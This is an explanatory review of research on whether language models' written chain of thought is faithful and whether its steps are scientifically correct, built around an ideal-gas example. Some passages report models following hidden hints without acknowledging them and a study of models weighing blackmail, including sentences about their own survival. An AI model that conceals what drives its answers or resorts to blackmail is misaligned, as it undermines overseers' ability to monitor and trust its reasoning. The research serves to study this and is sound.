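# Finding Scientific Errors in Reasoning That a Language Model Actually Uses

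## Stated reasoning and the two ways it can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it. It can answer a physics question immediately or first write out a series of steps that lead up to the answer. Those steps are its *stated reasoning*, which researchers also call its *chain of thought*. A *trace* is one complete piece of stated reasoning together with the final answer.

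Stated reasoning can go wrong in two ways. It can misdescribe how the model reached its answer, as when a model copies the answer from a hint and then writes a derivation to fit it. It can also describe the process accurately but include a false claim about the world that the model relied on, such as the wrong value for a constant. A reader may be able to find and fix this second kind of mistake, much as they would a wrong line in a student's homework.

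### Why models write their reasoning, and why people read it

Models began to write out steps because people asked them to. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts how researchers found that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step", or a few worked examples, greatly improved answers on complex tasks. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. This training mostly rewards good final answers, so the text before the answer improves only as far as it helps to reach a good one.

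*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect models to use the reasoning they write. The first is necessity. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even on tasks they could do without writing anything. When a model writes only out of habit, its answer need not depend on the text.

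Models may often write out reasoning from habit, even when they don't need it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. Each model finished the same trace 50 times from each step, to show how the chance of a given final answer changed. For the smallest model with its "thinking" mode off, the chance of a correct answer stayed above 50% from the first step onward in 24% of responses. With the mode on, the figure was 61%. The researchers think the model had in effect solved those problems before it began writing its reasoning.

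People read stated reasoning for several purposes. Developers look for signs of misbehavior, since a model that exploits a flaw in its task will often write that it is doing so. They also use the text to diagnose errors and to score single steps during training. In education, the steps may matter more than the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* when they argued for checking the steps. A student needs the steps to be true, whereas someone watching for misbehavior needs them to be the steps that the model actually took.

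### Faithfulness and correctness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. The usual definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about explanations of language-processing systems in general. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person. They also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation loses some information by simplifying.

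*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information flows from the prompt to the text and from the text to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, some information goes directly from the prompt to the answer. The text may still contain everything the answer requires, but that does not show that the model used it. The part of faithfulness that people can test by editing the text is *reliance*. A model relies on a step if changing the step would change the answer, and such a step is called *load-bearing*.

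A step's *correctness* depends on whether its claims are true of the problem, the science and the mathematics, not on the model's inner workings. A *false step* commits to a false claim, so steps that only try out an idea or openly make an approximation do not count.

Neither faithfulness nor soundness guarantees the other. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent association, across datasets and models, between measured unfaithfulness and whether the final answer was right. This result concerns answers rather than individual steps, but it gives no reason to expect apparent faithfulness and soundness to occur together.

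Neighboring fields use "faithful" in two other senses that are easily confused. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard test set, for faithfulness to a supplied document. A step passes if the document states or logically implies its claims. Human annotators labeled 2,044 steps in 437 traces, and 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. *GRACE* distinguishes this "context faithfulness" from faithfulness to the model's own process, and notes that a step can have either without the other. A context-faithful step can also be scientifically false, for example if it copies the wrong constant for helium from a handout.

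In the remaining sense, which comes from formal logic, a translation is faithful if it preserves the meaning of the original. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had models translate English premises into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean checks that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms match the English. In one case, the model DeepSeek-R1 translated a design *by* Max as a design that Max *adores*. Below, "faithful" means faithful to what produced the model's answer.

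### A gas in four traces

Suppose a user asks a model for the final temperature of a monatomic ideal gas (helium comes close) that starts at 300 K and doubles its volume in a reversible adiabatic expansion. "Adiabatic" means no heat enters or leaves the gas. "Reversible" means the gas pushes a piston back so slowly that it stays in equilibrium throughout.

The textbook chapter *The First Law of Thermodynamics* gives the relation T × V^(γ−1) = constant for such a process, where T is temperature and V is volume. The heat-capacity ratio γ is the heat needed to warm the gas by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. Doubling the volume therefore multiplies the temperature by 2^(−(γ−1)). A monatomic gas has γ = 5/3, so the answer is 300 × 2^(−2/3), or about 189 K. If the model wrongly takes γ = 7/5, it gets 300 × 2^(−2/5), or about 227 K. This is an easy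 mistake because 7/5 is close to the right value for nitrogen and oxygen at room temperature.

The written value can be true or false, and the answer can depend on it or not. That makes four cases:

| | The answer depends on the written value | The answer does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **True step** | Writes 5/3, computes 189 K from it | Writes 5/3, but takes 189 K from a hint in the prompt |
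| **False step** | Writes 7/5, computes 227 K from it | Writes 7/5, but answers 189 K |

The two traces in the top row can be identical word for word, but changing the 5/3 would change the answer in only one of them. Editing tests of reliance are based on this difference. The hint in the example is also realistic. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 cases in which 12 reasoning models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of them, the model acknowledged the hint neither in its reasoning nor in its answer text. The wrong answers in these cases were evidence that the models had used the hints, but a correct hint leaves no wrong answer to reveal its influence.

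In the bottom row, the formula gives 227 K for a ratio of 7/5, so a model that writes 7/5 and answers 189 K must have got its answer some other way. It may have used the right ratio internally or seen the problem before; the text does not show which. In a *silent correction* like this one, the answer is right although the text contains an error that the model never retracts. An answer of 227 K is good evidence that the model used the false ratio, but not quite proof, since the prompt might also have contained 227 K.

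Real traces are messier than this. In one from Uesato and colleagues, the problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the correct answer of 12. The statement about days is nonsense, but the multiplication is correct. Whether the model relied on this step therefore depends on whether "the step" means the statement or the multiplication.

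In a second problem, the same gas, again at 300 K, doubles its volume by rushing into a vacuum. No heat flows this time either, but the gas has nothing to push against, so it does no work and its internal energy stays the same. The temperature of an ideal gas depends only on its internal energy, so it stays at 300 K. The course notes *The Adiabatic Expansion of an Ideal Gas* list this as an exception to the reversible formula, because the gas is not in equilibrium while it expands. A model that overlooks the exception writes 5/3, does the arithmetic correctly and answers 189 K.

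The ratio and the calculation in that trace are correct, and the formula is a true law, but it doesn't apply to this process. A *checker*, meaning any person or program that looks for false steps, would find the 7/5 mistake by looking up a constant, but would have to understand the physical situation to find this one. The number 189 K doesn't reveal the error by itself, since it was the right answer to the earlier question. The 7/5 mistake is a knowledge error, and this one is a misapplied law.

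### Two lines of research

Research on step correctness began slightly before the work that cast doubt on stated reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used about 800,000 human labels on single steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a trace for correctness. Evidence that stated reasoning can mislead came the same year. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes how Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer, and the models' answers shifted while their reasoning didn't mention the influence. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning itself and found that models relied on it heavily in some tasks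 and mostly ignored it in others. The two lines of research seldom met, partly by design. Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against using correct answers or human judgments of quality to test faithfulness, because one should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. This is sensible advice for measuring faithfulness, but the resulting tests don't measure whether the reasoning is correct. People who scored steps compared the text with the problem and didn't need to know what the model had computed. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents the result as reasoning that humans endorse, which is not the same as reasoning that the model uses. Each line of research mentioned the other's concerns only in passing. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written traces need not represent a model's internal reasoning, and *Lie to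 Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness, cites the success of step scoring as a motive for its own question.

### Why a false step that the model uses is worth finding

When a model writes 7/5 and uses it to reach its answer, the written error is the real cause of the mistake, so a reader can replace it with 5/3 and expect the answer to change to 189 K. If the model writes 7/5 but answers 189 K anyway, the same correction fixes only the text.

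*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) includes two real traces that show the difference, both with wrong answers. In one, the model wrote that 1024 leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33 (it leaves 1), made three more errors of the same sort, and carried the wrong remainders into later products, which led to its answer. Correcting only the final number would leave the faulty derivation in place. In the other trace, the model wrongly judged two statements sufficient to solve a puzzle about digits, but no later step used that judgment. The answer was wrong because it conflicted with valid results the model had already written, so correcting the false step would not have corrected the answer. A grader who looks only at final answers would mark both traces wrong but could not tell which repair each one needs.

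Some evidence suggests that many mistakes do arise in the text. Du and colleagues found that their models were committed to a wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of incorrect responses without thinking mode, and in 12.4% with it. However, the step that most often shifted the outcome in incorrect responses was the one that stated the final answer. This suggests that the model without thinking mode often settled on its answer only at the very end, so those traces may contain no earlier false step.

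Once a false step is found, it also has to be repaired. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, reported that the models of the time were poor at locating their own logical mistakes, but performed better on all five reasoning tasks once the researchers supplied the location. On harder problems, the location alone helps less. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, tested a small Qwen3 model on 334 competition mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. When the model continued from its first false step, it succeeded 0.0713% of the time. Cutting the trace just before that step and letting the model try again left the rate practically unchanged, at 0.0726%. Replacing the step with a corrected one raised it to 1.56%.

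That is a 22-fold gain, but the success rate is still very low, and the model was given a reference solution when it wrote the corrections. Without the solution, the rate was 0.171%. The model could hardly solve these problems. A slip like 7/5, where the model may well have the right value available, should be easier to correct, but the experiment does not test that.

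## Testing whether an answer depends on a written step

Researchers test whether an answer depends on a written step by changing the step and letting the model continue from there. Most have put a mistake into sound reasoning to see whether the answer went wrong. Someone who already suspects an error in a trace can instead correct it and see whether the answer changes to match.

### What reliance means

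Models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same opening can lead to different answers on different runs. Reliance is therefore a difference between two probabilities. Let *s* be the step as the model wrote it, *s′* a replacement, and *a* some final answer. The effect of the replacement on that answer is

P(*a* | problem, earlier text, *s′*) − P(*a* | problem, earlier text, *s*)

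An experimenter estimates each probability by having the model continue many times from the same point and counting how often it gives *a*. The step is load-bearing if the difference is clearly above or below zero.

The replacement has to change the step's meaning. Rewriting 5/3 as 1.667, for example, should not change the answer even if the answer depends on that step. If the later steps stay in place, they can carry the old value through to the answer and hide the effect of the replacement, so many tests delete them and let the model write them again.

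A large effect shows that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text describes the computation behind it. Suppose the prompt for the gas problem had included a remark that the answer is 227 K. The model might write 7/5 because that value leads to 227 K, and never mention the remark. Changing the ratio to 5/3 could still change the answer to 189 K, so the answer would depend on that step even though the reasoning left out why the model wrote it.

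In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real traces. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and picked 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the opening sentences of the trace, and let the model continue 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often when they pasted in more of the trace, which shows that it was using the text and that the text carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

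### Early tests

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited a language model's written reasoning in four ways. To test whether the answer depends on the content of the steps, they cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer immediately, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. They reworded the reasoning to test whether the answer depends on the exact phrasing, and replaced it with meaningless filler to test whether the model benefits just from having more text to compute over.

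A model can also reach the right answer after an inserted mistake by openly correcting it. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated open corrections from silent ones. They changed a number in correct solutions to arithmetic word problems, had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue from the altered text, and read the continuations by hand. They call it a faithful recovery when the model points out the error and then fixes it, and an unfaithful recovery, or silent correction, when the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error.

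When the inserted number was off by 101 rather than by 1, GPT-4 pointed out the error more often and corrected it silently less often. Claude 3 Opus instead made many more silent corrections and pointed out slightly fewer errors. Yee and colleagues took such differences between the two kinds of recovery as evidence that separate mechanisms produce them.

They also found that GPT-4 recovered most often when the altered number contradicted one stated earlier, and least often when they had altered a calculated number in two places so that the text stayed consistent. A single changed number can leave clues to the original value, and a model that uses those clues will seem to rely on the step less than it does.

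### The continuation test

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a much larger test on single steps. They began with questions a model had answered correctly in three or more steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. They did not ask for the answer in a new message, because the model could then have solved the problem again from the question.

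In one of their examples, the original step adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8, and the altered step adds 7 instead and gets 12. The outcome is *silent bypass* if the model continues with 8 without mentioning the change, *self-correction* if its output states that the problem gives 3 apples, not 7, and *error propagation* if it continues with 12 and gets the wrong answer. Only error propagation is evidence that the answer depended on the altered step.

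The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, and produced 21,238 labeled continuations of 7,691 correct solutions. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks).

| Question set | Accuracy before editing | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
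|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it followed the altered step. This fits the idea that models rely on written reasoning most when they cannot solve a problem without it. But when a model ignores the altered step without saying so, that does not prove its written reasoning is unfaithful. The model may do the same sum internally that it writes down, in which case the text is accurate even though the answer doesn't depend on it.

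Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts", although only 54 continuations came from that subject. The science subjects fell in between:

| MMLU subject | Accuracy before editing | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 88% | 13.9% |
| Anatomy | 70% | 25.0% |
| College chemistry | not given | 25.6% |
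| Conceptual physics | 68% | 27.0% |
| High-school chemistry | 69% | 30.6% |
| High-school physics | 67% | 35.2% |

In high-school physics, about a third of the altered steps led to a wrong answer. But most of the edits, such as confidently asserting a wrong option, ruling out the right one or drawing a misleading analogy, were not the kind of false scientific claim a model would make by itself. Negating a factual claim was the edit most like a knowledge error, and it propagated in only 8.5% of MMLU cases, compared with 31.0% for confidently asserting a wrong option. The physics figure may therefore overstate how often one inserted false fact would change the answer.

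Error propagation also depended on the position of the edited step. Across all three question sets, it was 33.5% for early edits and 22.5% for late ones, partly because an early edit has more later steps to affect. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports a substantial drop in accuracy after small changes to a correct first step.

### Difficulty or type of edit

GSM8K was the easiest set and the only one in which the main experiment altered numbers instead of making false statements in words. Either difference could have caused its low rate of error propagation. Jia and Mu therefore tried verbal edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on harder tasks, including multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the resulting rates.

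| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They concluded that difficulty matters far more than the type of edit. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the regression explained, and the type of edit accounted for 0.8%.

The type of edit made little difference on GSM8K, but on multistep arithmetic numerical edits propagated more than three times as often as verbal ones. Verbal edits also propagated slightly less often there than on MMLU, although the regression ranked multistep arithmetic as the hardest task. On two other parts of BIG-Bench Hard, which involve logic and counting, numerical edits propagated less than 20% of the time. An edit seems to have to alter something the task uses in order to propagate. This is a reason to test a scientific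 trace by changing the suspect value itself rather than adding a general statement that some other answer is right.

The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. On multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, and more than doubling the number did so 64.5% of the time.

### How reliable the labels are

The study used simple rules to label the clearer continuations and the language model Claude Haiku to label most of the rest. To check these labels, two people independently labeled a sample of 500 continuations. They always agreed with each other on whether an error had propagated, and their consensus matched the study's labels in 96.2% of cases. When they also had to distinguish self-correction from silent bypass, agreement with the study's labels fell to 76.0%. Of 119 continuations that the study had counted as self-correction, the annotators considered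 86 to be silent bypass. The self-correction rates for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are therefore probably much too high.

The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably also too high. The annotators checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the study had counted as error propagation and found that 14 had reached the right answer, which the scoring program had misread. In a small random sample, the annotators found error propagation in 6 of 25 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, 4 of 27 from MMLU and none of 8 from GSM8K. The order of the three sets stays the same, but the gap between the top two is much smaller.

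The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which followed altered steps more often, at rates of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. The pattern was weaker in a small DeepSeek-R1 model trained to reason at length, with rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% on the same benchmarks. Jia and Mu tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

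### Predicting and changing the outcome from inside the model

Jia and Mu also looked for the three outcomes in Gemma's activations, the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that take activations as input. The best probe distinguished error propagation from the other outcomes with 86.2% accuracy. The best accuracy for sorting all three outcomes was 75.3%, only 8.1 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. Accuracy had been 99.9% with an earlier set of labels, but that figure was misleading because those labels partly tracked the type of edit.

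A probe can detect a pattern that has no influence on what the model does. To test for influence, the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. Across 11,556 continuations, this worked no better than pushing in a random direction. Pushing along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation and almost never changed a silent bypass. The probes are therefore somewhat useful for predicting whether a model will follow an altered step, but they don't explain why it does.

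### Inserted mistakes and natural ones

A model may detect an inserted mistake more easily than one of its own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. On GSM8K, the three DeepSeek-R1 models silently corrected the errors in 55–78% of cases.

Silent corrections of errors that arose without interference occurred in at most 1.9% of all problems. This is lower than 55% partly because such errors are rare. Among only the traces whose reasoning had gone wrong, the published figures imply a rate of at most about 11%, which is still far below 55%.

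Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to a hidden ability to detect errors. The models still recovered when the researchers hid the question, which is evidence against their simply solving the problem again. A simpler explanation for a gap is that an inserted mistake can land in a problem the model finds easy, whereas its own mistakes tend to occur in problems it finds hard. Under either explanation, a model that recovers from an inserted 7/5 might still follow a 7/5 that it wrote itself, so tests with inserted mistakes are likely to understate how much models rely on their own mistakes. Differences in how well models notice errors may also distort comparisons between them.

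Inserted text can be unnatural in other ways. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model considers blackmail, and inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into its reasoning. Neither these sentences nor similar ones copied from other traces had much effect on the decision. The researchers then sampled the next sentence repeatedly until the model itself produced one with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

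The method used to study blackmail decisions also applies to physics problems, though the two are very different. To see the effect of a false ratio that the model wrote unprompted, an experimenter can sample the step many times and keep a version that contains 7/5. This requires many more samples if the model rarely makes the mistake.

### The repair test

When a trace already contains a suspected error, nobody has to insert one. The experimenter can correct it instead:

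1. Work out which answer the corrected claim implies, before running the model.
2. Cut the trace just after the original claim, let the model continue many times, and count how often it gives that answer.
3. Replace the claim with the corrected one, change nothing else, and do the same again.
4. Subtract the first share from the second.

In the gas example, the corrected ratio of 5/3 gives 189 K. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 1 of 20 continuations reaches 189 K when the trace contains 7/5, and 17 of 20 do after the correction. The effect is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, which would be strong evidence that the written 7/5 caused the wrong answer. The estimate is rough because there are so few continuations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.91.

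Predicting the answer in advance is important because if the continuations moved away from 227 K but scattered over many values, the edit would have disturbed the model without showing that it uses the ratio as the formula requires. The correction should also be as short as possible. "The ratio is 5/3" is a fair correction, but "the ratio is 5/3, so the gas cools to 189 K" states the answer.

Even after a fair repair, the model might reach 189 K without using the written 5/3. Because 189 K is the correct answer, the model might produce it from what it learned in training once the false value is gone. Replacing the ratio with 4/3 would help to settle this, because 4/3 implies about 238 K, which the model is unlikely to produce unless it takes the ratio from the text. But the model may detect that 4/3 is a mistake, so an answer that did not follow from it would be hard to interpret.

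A third set of continuations starts just before the claim, so the model has to write that step again. If most of them write 5/3 and reach 189 K, the original error was due to chance and the model didn't need the correction. If most of them write 7/5 again, the model has probably learned something false about the gas.

### What happens after a repair

Yang and colleagues made all three comparisons in the experiment described above. The model found at least one right answer to 80 of the 334 problems after a correction, 31 when it restarted just before the error, and 29 when the error stayed in place. When a larger model wrote the corrections, the number rose to 101. The measured effect therefore depends on both the original step and the quality of the correction. To avoid giving the model the final answer, the researchers discarded corrections that contained it.

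On problems this hard, a model can use a correction and then make another mistake, so the low success rates in that experiment don't show that the model ignored its false steps. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repairing errors one at a time, starting with 100 wrong answers from a small Qwen3 model. A stronger model, which could see a reference solution, rewrote the stage that contained the earliest substantive error, and the small model continued from there. If the answer was still wrong, the stronger model repaired the next error. After one repair, 51 of the 100 answers were right, after two, 85, and after three, 95.

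We can't credit all of the first 51 to the repair, because the researchers report no comparison in which the same traces continued without one. Another of their experiments suggests that a second attempt alone could account for much of the 51. They took 100 problems that a somewhat bigger Qwen3 model had answered incorrectly, cut each trace just before its first error, and let the model continue without any correction. It reached the right answer 30.25% of the time. The models and problems differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but without this comparison, researchers could easily mistake the benefit of a second attempt for the benefit of the correction.

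Some methods for improving answers use only the second attempt. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes one that cuts the trace before the suspected error and lets the model write a new continuation. This may well fix the answer, but the new text can differ from the old in many ways, so fixing it doesn't show which claim caused the original failure.

A later mistake can hide the effect of a repair, so it is useful to look at the next step as well as the final answer. In the gas trace, the exponent should change from −2/5 to −2/3 as soon as the ratio changes. If it does, the model has used the correction, even if it then makes an arithmetic mistake. Yang and colleagues and Shen, Yao and colleagues both used mathematics problems, so their experiments don't measure how often correcting a false constant or a misapplied law would change an answer in science.

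### Steps that can stand in for each other

Changing one step at a time can miss the answer's dependence on written steps. Suppose that in the gas trace, the model first calculates 227 K from the temperature formula with a ratio of 7/5. It then confirms the result with an energy calculation that uses a heat capacity of 5/2 *R* per mole, where *R* is the gas constant. This repeats the same mistake, since a gas with that heat capacity has a ratio of 7/5. If the experimenter corrects only the ratio or only the heat capacity, the model can still arrive at 227 K using the other. Either edit alone would suggest that the edited step doesn't matter, even though the answer depends on the pair.

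When two steps state the same thing, the remedy is to correct both together. Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute, since a trace of ten steps has 45 pairs, but a reader can usually pick out the steps that match. Deleting the text after the edited step also removes later copies, though the model may write them again.

To address this problem, Macar and colleagues remove a sentence, let the model continue, and remove the same content again whenever it returns. The number of removals needed is the sentence's *resilience*. They then measure the sentence's effect using only traces from which the content has disappeared. In the blackmail scenarios, sentences that set out a plan had the largest effects by this measure, and statements about the model's own survival had almost none. A simpler measure had made all types of sentence look about equally important.

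*Thought Anchors* (2025), a resampling study, reports that sentences that make plans or express uncertainty influence the outcome more than sentences that recall facts or carry out calculations. A recalled fact such as a heat-capacity ratio could score low because the answer doesn't depend on it, or because the model would supply the same fact again a few lines later. Replacing the value with a corrected one, unlike deleting it, puts a competing claim in the text.

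### Comparing the text with the computation

No edit to the text can show directly how the model came to write it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to get at this by comparing the written steps with the activity inside the model. Their program, CIE-Scorer, works in four stages:

1. It selects a few words in each sentence, favoring places where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what came next.
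2. It traces which internal features contributed to those words. The result is a *circuit*, a graph of features and their influence on each other. The tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for parts of the model, whose features are easier to separate.
3. It combines the circuits into one graph of the whole trace, with a point for each sentence, and builds a second graph from the model's internal representations of the written sentences.
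4. It calculates the distance between the two graphs, which is the lowest cost of matching their sentences. The cost counts differences in content and differences in how the sentences connect. A large distance suggests unfaithful reasoning.

The program agreed with human labels of faithful and unfaithful reasoning 69–78% of the time on traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four areas, including biology. A detector based on inserting mistakes agreed 46–72% of the time, and a language model that judged the text agreed 53–74% of the time.

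These scores are indirect evidence, because nobody has a record of the true computation to compare them with. People assigned the labels by looking for signs such as a justification made up after the fact, and the program learned from labels of the same kind. Its accuracy therefore measures how well it predicts those human judgments. The program also gives each trace a single score, so it can't show whether the answer depended on the 7/5. It could help researchers choose which traces to test by editing, but they would still need to run those tests.

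### Models that outsiders cannot edit

An editing test needs a model that will continue from altered text, and circuit tracing needs access to the model's internals. In 2024, Yee and colleagues ran their edits on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus through the companies' public interfaces, but developers of closed models often don't allow such edits or don't show the full reasoning. An outsider can still send the correction in a new message, though the model may then start the problem over, which Jia and Mu wanted to avoid.

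Reading the trace gives some indirect evidence. The answer is more likely to depend on a false value that appears in every later line, like the wrong remainders in the trace from *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, than on one that never appears again. In either case, the model could have reached its answer another way.

Another test is to ask related questions and check whether the answers contradict each other. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model consistently gave the same answer to both, contradicting itself. This happened in 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. In some of these cases, the model cited different facts each time, such as two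 release dates for one film. Arcuschin and colleagues regard avoiding such contradictions as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

The same approach works for the gas. If the volume triples instead of doubling, a ratio of 7/5 gives about 193 K and the correct 5/3 gives about 144 K. A model that writes 7/5, answers 193 K, and gives answers that match 7/5 for other volumes too is almost certainly calculating with the false ratio. But without editing the written ratio, an outsider can't tell whether the model takes it from the text or would have used the same value without writing it down.

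## What counts as a scientific error, and the kinds there are

The repair test starts with a claim that someone already believes is false. A reader can check a heat-capacity ratio in a reference table, but many steps are harder to judge because the model may be guessing, simplifying, or using a convention that the reader doesn't share.

### A definition and eight hard cases

A step is false if the trace commits to a claim in that step and the claim is untrue of the problem, the science or the mathematics. A trace commits to a claim when it presents the claim as true or uses it later, and never retracts it. The checker should interpret the claim using any assumptions and conventions stated in the problem or the trace. The definition does not depend on the final answer.

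| Case | Example | Is the step false? |
|---|---|---|
| An idea tried and dropped | "If the ratio were 7/5, the gas would end at 227 K, but helium is monatomic." | No |
| A false claim made while exploring | "Helium is diatomic, so an energy method might be quicker." The model then switches methods and never returns to the claim. | Yes, though the answer may not depend on it |
| A declared idealization | "Assume that no heat leaks through the cylinder walls." | No, if the problem allows it |
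| An undeclared approximation | The trace treats a dense real gas as ideal without mentioning it. | Only if the difference matters at the precision the question asks for |
| A true claim with no justification | The trace uses the formula for adiabatic expansion without deriving it. | No |
| A convention with two standard values | "The work is negative", counting work done on the gas instead of by it. | No, if the trace keeps to that convention |
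| A disputed scientific question | The trace takes 73 km/s per megaparsec as the expansion rate of the universe, although another method gives about 67. | No, unless it claims that the question is settled |
| A valid step from an earlier error | "With a ratio of 7/5, the gas ends at 227 K." | The conclusion is false if the trace gives it as the answer, but the inference is sound |

It is often easy to see whether a model takes a claim back. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research-level theoretical physics, uses a similar rule in grading. An error that the model explicitly corrects does not spoil an otherwise complete answer, but an unresolved contradiction does. A checker that reads the trace while the model is still writing can only give a provisional verdict, because the model may correct the error later.

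Judging an approximation requires a standard of precision. The usual formula for a pendulum's period assumes small swings, and at 40° to each side it gives a period about 3% too short. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,034 problems from PhD qualifying exams, generally accepts numerical answers within 1% of the reference. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of 11,586 problems at the level of physics Olympiads, allows 5%. The same unstated approximation could therefore fail under the 1% rule and pass under the 5% rule.

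Declaring an approximation does not make it appropriate. In one problem from Zhao and colleagues, an observer moves at speed *v* along a straight line that passes a light source at distance *d*. The question asks what frequency the observer sees at distance *x* from the point of closest approach. If the source emits frequency *f* and β is *v* divided by the speed of light, the answer is

f′ = f × (1 − βx/√(d² + x²)) / √(1 − β²)

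The small model Qwen3.5-9B guessed that the question came from an early textbook chapter, called the classical approximation the expected answer, and left out the factor 1/√(1 − β²). It stated that it was approximating, so the false claim is about which answer was expected. At a tenth of the speed of light, the missing factor changes the result by only 0.5%, but at six tenths, the true frequency is 1.25 times the model's answer.

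The trace contains a second mistake. Before simplifying, the model wrote down a relativistic formula that holds only for motion directly toward or away from the source. At the point of closest approach, that formula gives *f*, but the correct value is f/√(1 − β²). Zhao and colleagues credit the model with recognizing the relativistic formula and record only the unwarranted approximation.

Graders sometimes mark down a true claim because the model has not justified it. In a problem from Xu and colleagues, two identical balls touch inside an insulated container, one starting at twice the absolute temperature of the other. A model used the standard formula for each ball's change in entropy and got the correct total. A human expert gave the step full marks, but GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, gave it half marks because the response did not explain the reversible path behind the formula.

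Such disagreements affect published statistics. Xu and colleagues define the first error in a trace as the earliest step that receives less than full marks, and report that Claude Opus 4.6 makes its first error at step 2.48 on average. Some of those steps may be true but thinly explained, so this figure is not quite the average position of the first false step.

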